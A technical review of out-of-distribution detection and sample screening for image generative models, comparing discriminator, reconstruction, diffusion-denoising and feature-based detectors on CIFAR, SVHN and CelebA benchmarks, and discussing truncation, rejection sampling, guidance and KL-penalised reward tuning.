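Across five combinations of in-distribution data and outliers, the methods that used a discriminator, an extra class for outliers or outlier exposure all had average miss rates between 18 and 20 per cent. Using an ordinary classifier's confidence gave an average miss rate of 61 per cent. The choice among the methods that used outliers therefore made little difference compared with having suitable outliers.

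Outlier exposure may also make a classifier less accurate. Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without it, then tested them on images of the same classes that came from other collections or had added corruption. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these images by over 10 per cent. They argue that a classifier trained to be uncertain about a wide range of images also becomes less able to handle harmless changes in appearance. They also found lower accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but Bitterwolf and colleagues measured almost no change there (95.1 per cent against 95.2). A separate discriminator avoids the problem because it doesn't change the classifier's predictions.

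### Generating outliers near the boundary

Nobody can collect examples of every kind of unfamiliar image. Lee and colleagues suggested that outliers close to the training data might be enough, because a classifier that has learned to be uncertain just outside the data may stay uncertain further out. They illustrated this with two clusters of points in the plane. When they scattered 100 outliers over a square 100 units wide, the classifier remained confident in large regions near the clusters. When they scattered the same number over a square 40 units wide, it was confident only at the clusters and uncertain everywhere else in the larger square.

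To produce such outliers for images, they modified a GAN by training the generator both to fool the discriminator and to produce images that leave the classifier uncertain about their class. The first objective pulls the images towards the training data, and the second pushes them away from regions where the classifier is confident, so they should end up around the edges of the training data. Training alternates between the networks. In each round, the discriminator learns to reject generated images, the generator adjusts to both objectives, and the classifier learns to label ID images correctly while staying uncertain about the generated ones.

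In two dimensions, the generated points surrounded the data. With images, the method outperformed classifiers trained on a fixed collection of outliers. When the threshold accepted 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary classifier failed to flag 86 per cent of LSUN images, while one trained with the method missed 61 per cent. With SVHN as the in-distribution data, misses on LSUN fell from 54 to 1 per cent.

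The effect of training on a fixed collection of outliers reversed when the ID and outlier datasets were swapped. With SVHN as ID, training on CIFAR-10 as outliers raised the AUROC against TinyImageNet from 0.646 to 1.000. With CIFAR-10 as ID, training on SVHN as outliers lowered it from 0.396 to 0.318. It seems that a classifier of house numbers can learn what other pictures look like from varied photographs, but a classifier of photographs learns very little about other photographs from house numbers.

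Two things weaken the case for generated outliers. Lee and colleagues tuned their settings on 1,000 images from each out-distribution and reported the best test result, so their detector benefited from real outliers even though its weights were not trained on them. Generated outliers also may not surround image data the way they can surround points in a plane. A ring of 100 points can enclose data in two dimensions, but in 3,072 dimensions there are so many directions away from the data that any generator will leave most of them unexplored. The 61 per cent miss rate on CIFAR-10 is consistent with large gaps in the outliers' coverage.

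### Outliers that resemble those in training

A classifier can also have an extra class for "something else". Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the optimal probability of this class is 1 − *P*(ID | *x*), so using it as the score is equivalent to using a discriminator. To test how far such a class generalises, Li and colleagues trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. They then showed it the other 96 classes.

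The network recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice. To explain this, Li and colleagues used BERT, a language model, to compare the meanings of the class names. Bottles and cans are close in meaning to the outliers from training, while hamsters and mice are closer to the porcupines. The test was harsh because it used only two classes of outliers, and a broad collection would surely do better. But the CIFAR-100 images accepted by the discriminator trained on OpenImages suggest that even after training on millions of varied outliers, a discriminator can still miss some kinds of OOD images.

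Detecting different kinds of outliers requires different features. Li and colleagues kept only the 32 directions in an ImageNet classifier's feature space that best separated ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. A detector based on feature distance then got better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images but worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist photographs. Training a discriminator on one kind of outlier selects features in a similar way, so the discriminator can lose the features needed to detect another kind.

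Finally, Li and colleagues tested how well a detector could do if it were trained on examples from the out-distribution. They trained a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of an image's features, on labelled images from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD, then tested it on unseen images from both. They call it an oracle because no real detector has access to such examples. Its error, defined as 1 minus the AUROC, was over 5 per cent even with features from the largest version of DINOv2, which had trained on a huge collection of web images. This means that in more than one in twenty pairs of an ID and an OOD image, the oracle ranked the OOD image as more familiar.

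Li and colleagues go too far in calling this error irreducible for any detector that uses those features. A more flexible classifier might separate images that a weighted sum cannot, and a detector with access to the pixels could use details that the encoder discards. Comparing the oracle with practical detectors is more useful. The best of the six they tested, none of which had trained on ImageNet-OOD images, scored well below the oracle on the same features. Much of that gap closed when they let a feature-distance detector use the directions that best separated the two collections, but an operator can't identify those directions without examples of the outliers.

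## Reconstruction and denoising as tests of membership

A reconstruction-based detector has a generative model reproduce an image, then measures how far the result is from the original. If the model can only produce images on or near the data manifold, it should reproduce an in-distribution image closely and an out-of-distribution image poorly, so the reconstruction error estimates the image's distance to the manifold. This method seems to avoid the discriminator's need for a second source of images and the density score's heavy dependence on how simple an image is.

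The test works only if the model's manifold lies close to real in-distribution images and far from out-of-distribution ones. Realistic samples do not establish either condition. For example, a generator could produce only convincing birds and still be unable to reproduce most photographs of real birds.

### Searching a GAN for the closest image

A GAN's generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z*, called a latent code, into an image. To reconstruct an image *x*, GAN inversion searches for the code

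*z** = argmin ‖*G*(*z*) − *x*‖,

which gives the closest image the generator can make. The remaining distance is the OOD score. An ordinary GAN has no network that maps images back to codes, so the search uses gradient descent. It computes how the distance changes with each entry of the code, adjusts the code slightly to reduce the distance, and repeats. Such a search can get stuck at a code that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

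Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, took precautions against this. For each search, they generated about 500 images, started from the code of the one closest to the target, and took 500 to 750 steps. They ran about four searches per target and kept the best result. For the StyleGAN family, they searched only the codes the generator normally draws from. Other inversion methods search a larger internal space that allows closer matches, but most points in that space lie outside the distribution the GAN defines.

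Friedman and Weiss first inverted images that the GANs had generated, searching for a latent code that reproduces each one. The search usually recovered an almost identical image, so it can find a matching code when one exists. The error was about ten times as large for training images. For a training photograph of a bird, the search on a StyleGAN-XL model trained on ImageNet returned a realistic picture of a different bird. They conclude that most training images do not lie on the learned manifold. Codes for real photographs might be harder to find, but it would be surprising if that alone explained a tenfold difference.

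The distance could still be a useful score if OOD images were even further away. To test this, Friedman and Weiss used a StyleGAN-XL trained only on blue herons to reconstruct photographs of sports cars. Many of the cars had the same error as herons, because the generator reproduced the background and left out the car. It reproduced single-colour images, and sometimes SVHN's house numbers, more accurately than herons. Its reconstructions generally kept the original's layout and main colours but lost the main object. A house number has little detail beyond its layout and colours, which probably explains the small errors.

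When the OOD images were single-colour images and house numbers, most of the GANs did worse than guessing, even when LPIPS replaced the pixel distance. LPIPS compares features from a pretrained network and is meant to match human judgements of similarity. With LPIPS, the distance to the nearest training image always did better than guessing. Friedman and Weiss compare this baseline to a GAN that can only reproduce its training images. Such a GAN would be a better detector than the GANs they tested, even though it could not generate new images.

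Distance to the manifold ignores how much of the manifold lies nearby. A generator might come close to a house number with a single rare code and close to a heron with many common ones. To account for this, Friedman and Weiss treated each generated image as the centre of a Gaussian cloud, which gives every image a density, and estimated that density by averaging over the codes. The heron model gave house numbers a higher density than unseen herons. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL scored 7.27 bits per dimension, compared with 3.35 for a Glow flow and 8 for a uniform density. The Gaussian assumption is crude and probably explains some of this poor result, but the training images also failed the typicality test for every GAN Friedman and Weiss tested.

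### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model can reconstruct an image without any search. The detector adds random noise to the image, applies the denoiser, and compares the result with the original. If *D* is the denoiser, σ the noise level and ε a draw of standard normal noise, the score is

*s*(*x*) = average of ‖*D*(*x* + σε) − *x*‖²

over many draws of ε, and usually over several noise levels. Diffusion models train by minimising essentially this quantity on their training images, so one might expect ID images to have lower errors than other images.

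The noise level determines what the score tests. With very little noise, most of the image is still visible, and a denoiser can restore almost any picture by smoothing it locally. With extreme noise, nothing of the original survives, so the best the denoiser can do is return the average training image. At intermediate levels, it has to use what it learned from the training images to fill in what the noise has hidden.

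A good denoiser may fill in unfamiliar images well too, as the diffusion transformer did with textures absent from its training set. Javid and colleagues derive a formula for when this makes the score fail. Let *D*_ID and *D*_OOD be the best possible denoisers for the two sources, and let *M*_ID and *M*_OOD be the average squared errors that they make on images from their own source. A detector uses only *D*_ID. Its average error on OOD images minus its average error on ID images is

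(*M*_OOD − *M*_ID) + average of ‖*D*_OOD − *D*_ID‖²,

where the average is over noisy OOD images. The detector needs this total to be positive.

The last term in the formula is the increase in error from using *D*_ID instead of *D*_OOD. Many clean OOD images could have produced a given noisy OOD image, and *D*_OOD returns their average, weighted by probability. Deviations from this average cancel out, so replacing it with any other output increases the expected squared error by exactly the squared distance between the two.

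Javid and colleagues call this term the score-mismatch energy, because the gradient of a log-density is called its score. By Tweedie's formula, the best denoiser moves a noisy image by σ² times the score of the density of noisy images, so the two denoisers disagree exactly where the two scores differ. The score-mismatch energy is never negative, but *M*_OOD − *M*_ID is negative when OOD images are easier to denoise than ID images. If they are much easier, this difference outweighs the mismatch, and the OOD images get lower errors on average.

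The average log-likelihood splits in much the same way, into divergence and entropy, so both scores combine a measure of disagreement with a measure of simplicity.

To test the explanation on trained networks, Javid and colleagues used a denoiser trained on SVHN as *D*_OOD. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID, SVHN's house numbers were much easier to denoise than the CIFAR photographs, and the mismatch offset only 18 to 51 per cent of that advantage. The sum of the two estimated terms was within 8.3 per cent of the measured gap at every noise level, so the formula describes real denoisers reasonably well. Denoising error gave an AUROC of 0.148 with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, 0.122 with CIFAR-100 as ID and SVHN as OOD, and 0.993 with SVHN as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, an asymmetry that flows also show.

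An earlier paper, *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025), claimed the opposite, that OOD images are guaranteed to have the larger average denoising error. It establishes only that *D*_ID does worse on OOD images than *D*_OOD would. That result does not cover the comparison a detector has to make, which is between two sets of images under one denoiser. In the paper's own experiments, denoising error had an average AUROC of only 0.652 over twelve dataset pairs. Shoushtari also co-wrote *DUO*, whose formula contradicts the earlier claim.

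### A failure with two training points

The simplest example of the failure is one-dimensional. Suppose the ID source produces +1 and −1 equally often, the OOD source always produces 0, and the detector adds noise with a standard deviation of 3. Given a noisy value *y*, the best denoiser returns a weighted average of +1 and −1, equal to tanh(*y*/9). Because the noise is larger than the distance between the two points, this average stays close to 0. Even at *y* = 3, it is only 0.32.

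A training point therefore has an expected squared error of about 0.90, while the OOD point at 0 has an error of about 0.09. By this score, the OOD point looks more familiar, although the training source never produces it. In the formula, the OOD source's own best denoiser always returns 0 and makes no error, so *M*_OOD − *M*_ID is −0.90. The mismatch adds 0.09, for a total of −0.81.

Reducing the noise to a standard deviation of 0.3 restores the correct order. The denoiser almost always maps noisy training points back close to their original values, so their expected error falls to about 0.001. It usually pulls noisy copies of 0 towards +1 or −1, which gives an error of about 0.77. Javid and colleagues prove a general version for ID data on two parallel sheets and OOD data on a sheet midway between them. They show that the error ranks the two sources correctly when the noise is small relative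 to the gap between the sheets, and in the wrong order when it is large.

Reducing the noise does not always solve the problem, however. Suppose the ID source is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD source has the same mean but half the standard deviation. With noise of standard deviation 1, the best denoiser for the ID source halves its input, and the expected error at a point *x* is *x*²/4 + 1/4. This averages 0.50 for the ID source and 0.31 for the OOD source. The OOD source has the lower error at every other noise level too. A source that varies less around the same mean gets a better score, just as it gets a higher density under a constant-volume flow.

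In the example with two points, the denoiser's uncertainty, measured by the variance of the possible originals, does separate the sources. When a noisy value is near 0, the original is about equally likely to have been +1 or −1, so the denoiser's answer is close to 0 and the variance is high. Noisy copies of the OOD point fall near 0 more often than noisy copies of a training point, so their average variance is higher. Javid and colleagues prove that this ordering holds in the two-sheet model at every noise level, even where reconstruction error gives the reverse ordering.

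The difference in average variance can still be too small to use. With noise of standard deviation 3, the average is 0.908 for the OOD point and 0.899 for a training point. The variance at a single noisy copy typically differs from its average by about 0.11. Under the lighter noise, the averages are 0.23 and 0.001. Javid and colleagues show that the variance separates the sources perfectly in their model, but only if the detector averages over unlimited noisy copies of each image.

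A detector can measure the uncertainty without listing the possible originals. Miyasawa showed that the variance equals σ² times the rate at which the denoiser's output changes with its input. In the example, tanh(*y*/9) has a slope of 1/9 at *y* = 0, and multiplying by σ² = 9 gives 1, which is the variance of a fair choice between +1 and −1. The same relation holds for images, with a covariance matrix in place of the variance and a matrix of derivatives in place of the slope. The uncertainty is therefore high when a slight change in the noisy image changes the denoiser's output a lot.

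### What each diffusion detector measures

Detectors built on diffusion models since 2023 use these ideas in different ways. The descriptions of DDPM-OOD, DiffPath and GEPC below follow *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026), which reimplemented all three.

DDPM-OOD (2023) is the closest to plain reconstruction. It adds noise to copies of an image at several levels, then denoises each copy in many small steps. It compares the squared error of each reconstruction with the usual error for in-distribution images at that noise level, and combines the results. An error that is normal after heavy noise can therefore be suspicious after light noise. LMD (2023) hides part of the image and uses the diffusion model to fill it in.

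DiffPath (2024) follows an image as it moves from clean to noisy in about ten steps, rather than comparing a reconstruction with the original. At each step, it summarises the denoiser's estimate of the noise as a single number, such as the average of its squared entries. It then computes six statistics that describe the typical size of these numbers and how much they change from one step to the next. DiffPath fits a simple density to these statistics for in-distribution images and flags any image whose statistics are unlikely under that density. Only this last stage depends on the in-distribution images, so the diffusion model can be trained on another dataset.

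GEPC (2026) denoises a noisy image and a flipped or rotated copy of it, undoes the flip or rotation in the second result, and compares the two results. The assumption is that they differ less for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. This assumption seems less natural for images such as house numbers, which rarely appear upside down in training, but GEPC compares the difference with its usual level on ID images.

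EigenScore (2025) measures uncertainty in denoising. It changes the noisy image slightly in one direction and then in the opposite one, measures how much the denoised image changes, and searches for the directions with the largest effect. The score is the sum of the leading eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the few most uncertain directions. Shoushtari and colleagues leave out the smaller eigenvalues because, under heavy noise, they expect them to reflect mostly the noise itself. In their experiments, using one eigenvalue gave a slightly higher average AUROC (0.840) than using three (0.834).

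DUO makes a similar measurement inside the network instead of at its output. It changes the noisy image in 32 random directions, records how the activations at one intermediate layer respond, and sums the three largest eigenvalues of these responses. It then rescales this sensitivity and the ordinary denoising error by their usual values on ID images and combines them.

Javid and colleagues use a small example to show how the sensitivity of a network's activations to its input can distinguish ID from OOD inputs even when the activations themselves cannot. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and OOD inputs between 2 and 2.5. A network computes a feature that equals *x* for ID inputs and 2(*x* − 2) for OOD inputs. In both cases the feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its value doesn't help tell them apart. But raising an input by 0.01 raises the feature by 0.01 for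 ID inputs and by 0.02 for OOD inputs. The example shows that such a case is possible, but not that real denoisers behave this way.

DUO also requires a choice of layer and a weight for each measurement. It sets both without OOD images by using rotated and vertically flipped ID images as stand-ins. It selects the layer whose sensitivity best separates the transformed images from the originals, and weights each measurement according to how strongly it responds to the transformed images. For CIFAR-10, the selected layer separated the two sets with an average AUROC of 0.87. The method assumes that a layer sensitive to these transformations will also be sensitive to OOD images such as faces or house numbers.

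### The November 2026 comparison

Javid and colleagues compared these detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. They used each dataset as ID against each of the other three, making twelve pairs. The table lists the average AUROC over all twelve and the AUROC on four of the harder pairs, with the ID dataset first. The last column gives the time to score one image on an A100 GPU.

| Score | Average of 12 pairs | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 / CelebA | Seconds per image |
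|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion log-likelihood | 0.584 | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.480 | 0.484 | – |
| LMD | 0.771 | 0.821 | 0.601 | 0.569 | 0.595 | 190.85 |
| GEPC | 0.784 | 0.750 | 0.582 | 0.427 | 0.563 | 0.15 |
| DiffPath | 0.784 | 0.729 | 0.554 | 0.475 | 0.887 | 0.29 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.817 | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.496 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.427 | 9.48 |
| DUO, denoising error only | 0.704 | 0.148 | 0.601 | 0.524 | 0.697 | – |
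| DUO, sensitivity only | 0.856 | 0.988 | 0.861 | 0.633 | 0.501 | – |
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.544 | 0.28 |

DUO has the highest average and runs more than 30 times as fast as EigenScore, which comes second. Most of DUO's performance comes from sensitivity, which alone outperforms every rival detector. The denoising error helps most when SVHN is the in-distribution dataset, where it raises the AUROC against CIFAR-10 from 0.861 to 0.995. CIFAR-10's photographs are harder to denoise than SVHN's house numbers, so they correctly receive higher errors.

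DUO's average overstates how well it handles photographs. On all six pairs with CelebA or SVHN as ID, DUO scores at least 0.994. On the other six, with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID, it averages 0.796, compared with 0.716 for EigenScore. Both detectors do poorly when CIFAR-100 is ID. DUO's 0.657 against CIFAR-10 is the best result on that pair, but its lead of 0.015 over EigenScore could easily be due to chance, because Javid and colleagues tested each detector on 500 ID and 500 OOD images, which gives an AUROC in this range a standard error of nearly 0.02.

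Against CelebA, DUO scores 0.544, below the 0.697 of its denoising error alone. DUO's weights, chosen with rotated and flipped images, favour sensitivity, which is no better than guessing on this pair. DiffPath scores 0.887, but it used a diffusion model trained on CelebA for every pair in this comparison. Its higher score here may be partly because the model had trained on faces, which are the OOD images in this pair.

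Javid and colleagues also used real OOD images as validation data to choose DUO's layer and noise levels. The average score rose to 0.920, which they take as a sign that better selection could improve the detector. The results for individual pairs suggest that selection mainly helped DUO detect the kind of outlier it was shown, much as training does for a discriminator. The validation images came from CelebA, or from CIFAR-10 when CelebA was ID. Scores rose on the three pairs with CelebA as OOD, most of all for CIFAR-100, from 0.544 to 0.769. On the eight pairs whose OOD dataset had not supplied validation images, the average went from 0.918 to 0.917.

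DUO's average lead over EigenScore is 0.059 using Javid and colleagues' results for EigenScore, but 0.028 using the EigenScore paper's best average of 0.869. Nearly three-quarters of the difference comes from CIFAR-100 against CelebA, where Javid and colleagues report 0.427 for EigenScore and its own paper reports 0.700. Shoushtari and colleagues tuned the noise levels and averaging method on a validation set for the EigenScore paper's main results. With fixed settings, they report an average of 0.834 and a score of 0.448 on that pair, close to what Javid and colleagues found.

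The figures for diffusion log-likelihood, LMD, DDPM-OOD and DiffPath are identical in the two papers, so the second table does not independently confirm the first. The log-likelihood scores are also oddly close to chance, at 0.545 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.635 with the two swapped, while flows score about 0.06 and 0.99. Diffusion models usually favor simple images as strongly as flows do, and assign their highest densities to cartoons and nearly blank pictures, so one would expect similarly extreme scores. A noisy estimate of the likelihood could explain the difference. A better estimate would not necessarily raise the average, though, since a very low score in one direction would offset a very high one in the other.

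DDPM-OOD and DUO's denoising error both measure reconstruction, but on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, DDPM-OOD scored 0.944 and DUO's denoising error scored 0.148. DUO uses light to moderate noise and removes it in one step, while DDPM-OOD starts from a range of noise levels and rebuilds the image in many steps. The reconstruction method evidently matters a great deal. DDPM-OOD's method isn't reliable either, since with 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet photographs as ID, it scored 0.208 against SVHN, where DUO scored 0.952.

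DUO's advantage was largest on bigger images. With a model trained on photographs of human faces at 256 by 256 pixels, DUO scored 0.999 against both animal faces and microscope images. GEPC, the next best, averaged 0.826. EigenScore scored close to chance on the animal faces, at 0.532. On ImageNet against a collection of textures, DUO scored 0.813, behind an updated version of DiffPath at 0.860.

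### Testing the scores on one shared model

A detector may do well because it has a good score, or because it uses a better diffusion model, more suitable noise levels or more computation. To separate these explanations, Rouzoumka and colleagues ran several detectors on the same frozen diffusion models, with matched noise levels, and counted how many times each detector ran the network per image. They used two diffusion model designs, the older improved diffusion and the newer EDM, both trained on CIFAR-10. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, and the OOD datasets also included CIFAR-100 and a collection of textures, again giving twelve ID-OOD pairs.

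The comparison also includes MSMA, from 2021, and Canonical Feature Snapshots (CFS), proposed by Rouzoumka and colleagues. MSMA measures the size of the denoiser's noise estimate at ten noise levels and fits a density to the ten numbers. CFS adds a little noise and runs the network once. It records the mean and standard deviation of each channel's activations at two layers, then measures how far these values are from their averages on ID images, in units of their usual spread.

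| Detector | Network runs per image | Average AUROC, improved diffusion | Average AUROC, EDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD (2023) | 364 | 0.550 | 0.559 |
| GEPC (2026) | 8 | 0.616 | 0.774 |
| DiffPath (2024) | 10 | 0.778 | 0.792 |
| MSMA (2021) | 10 | 0.792 | 0.796 |
| CFS (2026) | 1 | 0.887 | 0.916 |

MSMA, the oldest detector in the table, does at least as well as DiffPath and better than GEPC. Several years of new scores therefore brought no clear improvement under equal conditions among detectors that use only the denoiser's output. The choice of model can matter more than the choice of score. GEPC gains 0.158 when it is moved from one model design to the other. When Rouzoumka and colleagues replaced the model trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on CelebA, MSMA's average rose by 0.089 with improved diffusion, from 0.792 to 0.881, but hardly changed with EDM. That gain is larger than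 DUO's lead over EigenScore in the November comparison.

The study is less informative about reconstruction because its model was trained on CIFAR-10 even when faces or house numbers counted as ID. There is no reason to expect a CIFAR-10 model to reproduce faces better than photographs of trucks, so DDPM-OOD was at a severe disadvantage, and its score of 0.55 is little guide to how it performs with a model trained on the right dataset. MSMA, DiffPath, GEPC and CFS are less affected, because each learns how the model normally responds to ID images. In this setup, they use the diffusion model as a general-purpose measuring instrument, and a low score does not mean that the image resembles the model's own training data.

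Rouzoumka and colleagues also have a stake in the result because they designed CFS, although they also designed GEPC, which did poorly. They left out EigenScore because it was much slower to run and some of the public models did not work reliably, and DUO appeared later. The study therefore does not show how much of DUO's lead would remain on a shared model.

In both papers, the most convincing gain comes from using the network's internal features instead of its output. On the shared EDM model, moving from the best output-based score to CFS raised the average from 0.796 to 0.916 with a tenth of the computation. Javid and colleagues used one denoiser per ID dataset, and sensitivity at an intermediate layer scored 0.856, compared with 0.704 for denoising error. They also found that intermediate layers generally detected OOD images better than the output did. The final layers turn the network's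 features into an image, which may discard some of the information that distinguishes ID from OOD images.

CFS still depends on the noise level. It worked well over a broad range of light noise, but dropped to about 0.50, the level of guessing, when Rouzoumka and colleagues used heavy noise. Calibrating it on 100 ID images worked as well as using the full set. When the researchers kept the same features but scored each image by its distance to the nearest ID images, the average rose to 0.910 with improved diffusion and 0.950 with EDM. This score is similar to the nearest-neighbour test that outperformed GAN inversion, and it uses neither reconstruction nor a fitted density.

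## Keeping generated images close to the data

A developer can also apply these scores while a generative model is producing images, either to discard poor ones or to steer the model away from them. This is easier in one respect than screening images from outside, because a discriminator can train on the generator's own output and the developer doesn't have to guess where the OOD images will come from. That advantage lasts only while the generator keeps producing the kinds of images it produced during the discriminator's training.

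### Truncating the latent code

The simplest method, truncation, uses no detector. The entries of a GAN's latent code are usually drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and truncation redraws any that fall outside a chosen range, such as −1 to 1. This helps because extreme entries are rare in training, so the generator often produces worse images from them.

Ordinary codes with 128 entries lie about √128 ≈ 11.3 units from the origin. Codes truncated to that range lie about 6.1 units from it, where ordinary sampling almost never produces a code. GAN training doesn't require the generator to work well there. It usually does, but Brock, Donahue and Simonyan found that some of their larger BigGAN networks produced damaged images from truncated codes.

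When truncation works, the images look cleaner but vary less. If the range shrinks to zero, every code becomes all zeros and the generator always returns the same image. Truncation also removes realistic but rare images along with bad ones, because it limits the codes without any check on the images. It cannot add anything the generator has not learned to make.

### Rejecting some of the samples

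Rejection sampling does examine each image. Let *q* be the density of the generator's images, *p* the density of the training images, and *M* an upper bound on the ratio *p*/*q*. The sampler keeps each generated image with probability

*p*(*x*) / (*M* *q*(*x*)).

Rejection sampling keeps each generated image with probability *p*/(*Mq*), where *p* is the image's density under the training distribution, *q* is its density under the generator, and *M* is an upper bound on *p*/*q*. The density of the kept images is proportional to *q* × *p*/(*Mq*) = *p*/*M*, so they follow the training distribution exactly. Discriminator rejection sampling, proposed by Azadi, Olsson and colleagues in 2018, calculates *p*/*q* as *D*/(1 − *D*), where *D* is the output of a GAN's discriminator. If *M* is 10, an image with an output of 0.8 has a ratio of 4 and is kept 40 per cent of the time, while an image with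 an output of 0.5 has a ratio of 1 and is kept 10 per cent of the time.

Rejection sampling corrects the proportions of what the generator already makes. Suppose half the training images show horses and half show trucks, but 80 per cent of the generated images show horses. The ratios are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for horses and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for trucks. With *M* = 2.5, the sampler keeps a quarter of the horses and all of the trucks, which makes them equally common. If the training images also include ships but the generator never produces one, rejection cannot add them.

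On average, the sampler accepts one image in *M*. The true bound is unknown, so a practical sampler must estimate it, for example with the largest ratio in a batch of generated images. One overconfident discriminator output can then make sampling very slow. An output of 0.999 gives a ratio of 999, and with that as the bound, the sampler has a 0.4 per cent chance of accepting an image with an output of 0.8. A lower cap saves time but leaves images whose ratios exceed it underrepresented.

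The ratios are also accurate only if the discriminator is. If a developer retrains the generator or changes how it samples, the new images may fall in regions where the old discriminator had no training data, making its output unreliable.

Razavi and colleagues instead discard images that a pretrained classifier labels with low confidence, as Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) note in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*. This removes many failed images, but a real photograph of an unusual dog may also get low confidence. The surviving images are therefore easier to classify than the training data, whereas exact rejection with *p*/*q* would reproduce the training data's mix of easy and hard images.

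### Steering a diffusion sampler

Generating an image with a diffusion model takes many steps, so discarding finished images wastes a lot of computation. Discriminator guidance corrects the image at each step instead. At any noise level, the denoiser's output determines the gradient of the log-density of the model's noisy images, which the sampler follows. If *q* is that density and *p* is the density of training images with the same amount of noise, then

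gradient of log *p* = gradient of log *q* + gradient of log(*p*/*q*).

A discriminator trained on noisy images from both sources estimates the last term as the gradient of log[*D*/(1 − *D*)]. For example, suppose the noisy training values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model's follow one with mean 1 and the same standard deviation. The gradient of the model's log density at *x* is 1 − *x*, which pulls samples towards 1. The log ratio is ½ − *x*, whose gradient is −1 everywhere. The sum of the two gradients is −*x*, which pulls samples towards 0, the mean of the training values.

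Unlike rejection, guidance can move an image to a region the generator rarely reaches. But it relies on the slope of the discriminator's output, and training controls only the output. If the estimated log ratio is correct except for a sinusoidal ripple with amplitude 0.01 and period 0.001, the error never exceeds 0.01 and barely affects the loss. Yet the ripple's slope reaches about 63, much larger in magnitude than the correct slope of −1. Strong guidance also takes the sampler off its usual path, to noisy images that were rare or absent in the discriminator's training data.

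### Looking for rare but realistic images

The methods so far try to reproduce the training distribution. Sehwag and colleagues instead wanted images from its sparse regions, such as a familiar animal in an unusual pose or setting. An ordinary diffusion sampler produces such images about as rarely as they occur in the data. They couldn't rely on the model's likelihood to find these regions, because it correlated poorly with two measures of how densely the data is packed around an image.

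They used a classifier's features instead. For each class, they fitted a Gaussian to the features of the training images and defined an image's hardness as its negative log-likelihood under the Gaussian for its class. At every denoising step, a guidance term of strength α pushes the image towards greater hardness for its own class relative to the other classes.

Ruined images also count as hard, however, and the sampler produced them when α was large. Sehwag and colleagues therefore added a term of strength β from a discriminator trained to distinguish real images from ordinary samples of the same diffusion model. With α fixed at 0.5, raising β increased the share of images that counted as realistic by a standard measure based on the support of the training data. They chose 0.5 for both α and β.

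With these settings, the images came from sparser regions than ordinary samples by three measures: hardness, average distance to the five nearest neighbours, and each image's local density relative to its neighbours'. The researchers computed all three with a different network from the one that steered the sampler, so the results are less likely to reflect only quirks of the steering network.

Guidance saved the most time on the rarest images. On one A100 GPU, collecting 5,000 images from the hardest of three ranges took 16.8 days with ordinary sampling and rejection, but 2.8 days with guidance. In the easiest range, it took 1.88 days with guidance and 1.99 days without it.

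A model might produce rare images by copying the few rare ones in its training set. To check for this, Sehwag and colleagues measured the distance from each of 50,000 generated ImageNet images to its nearest training image. The average was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for unseen real photographs. The larger distance rules out widespread copying but doesn't show that the images are good, because low-quality images would also lie far from the training set. They also inspected the 500 closest pairs by eye and found variations on training images but no copies.

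The discriminator in this sampler was trained on ordinary samples, but the sampler applies it to images that ordinary sampling rarely produces, so it is least reliable on the images where the method most needs it. Sehwag and colleagues found a separate problem with the hardness term, which the sampler sometimes raised by changing the colours, zoom or background. They warn that the sampler could exploit a classifier's biases by simply removing the background.

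### Penalties for leaving a base model

Developers often tune a finished generator to a reward, such as a network's prediction of how highly people would rate an image. To keep the tuned model from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty and maximise

average reward − β KL(tuned ‖ base),

where β now sets the strength of the penalty and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *r* is the reward, the best possible tuned model has a density proportional to

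base(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/β).

The density of a diffusion model's final image is hard to compute, so a developer can apply the penalty at each denoising step instead. If both models draw the next image from a normal distribution with variance σ² for every pixel value, the divergence at that step is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². The sum of these divergences over all steps, averaged over the tuned model's samples, is an upper bound on the divergence between the two models' distributions of finished images.

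Under this formula, the result can depend sharply on β. Suppose ordinary images have a reward of 0, but one in a million images from the base model has a defect that the reward network wrongly scores at 10. With β = 1, tuning multiplies the odds of the defect by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, so it appears in about 2 per cent of images. With β = 0.5, the factor is *e*²⁰, or about 485 million, so the defect appears in 99.8 per cent of images. The divergence is then nearly log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8, so the penalty is about 6.9, less than the gain in reward.

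The penalty thus limits how far the whole distribution moves, not how bad an individual image can be. It rules out an image only if the base model gives it zero density, and trained models give some density to images unlike their training data. The penalty also leaves the base model's faults in place, and it discourages good and bad images equally when the base model is equally unlikely to produce them.

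### Searching for the highest score

Without a penalty, a search can find the image that a fixed network scores highest, which may be far from any training image. If a discriminator distinguishes training images from darker generated ones by brightness alone, the image that maximises its output may be completely white. The generator never produces such an image, so the flaw does no harm during ordinary sampling.

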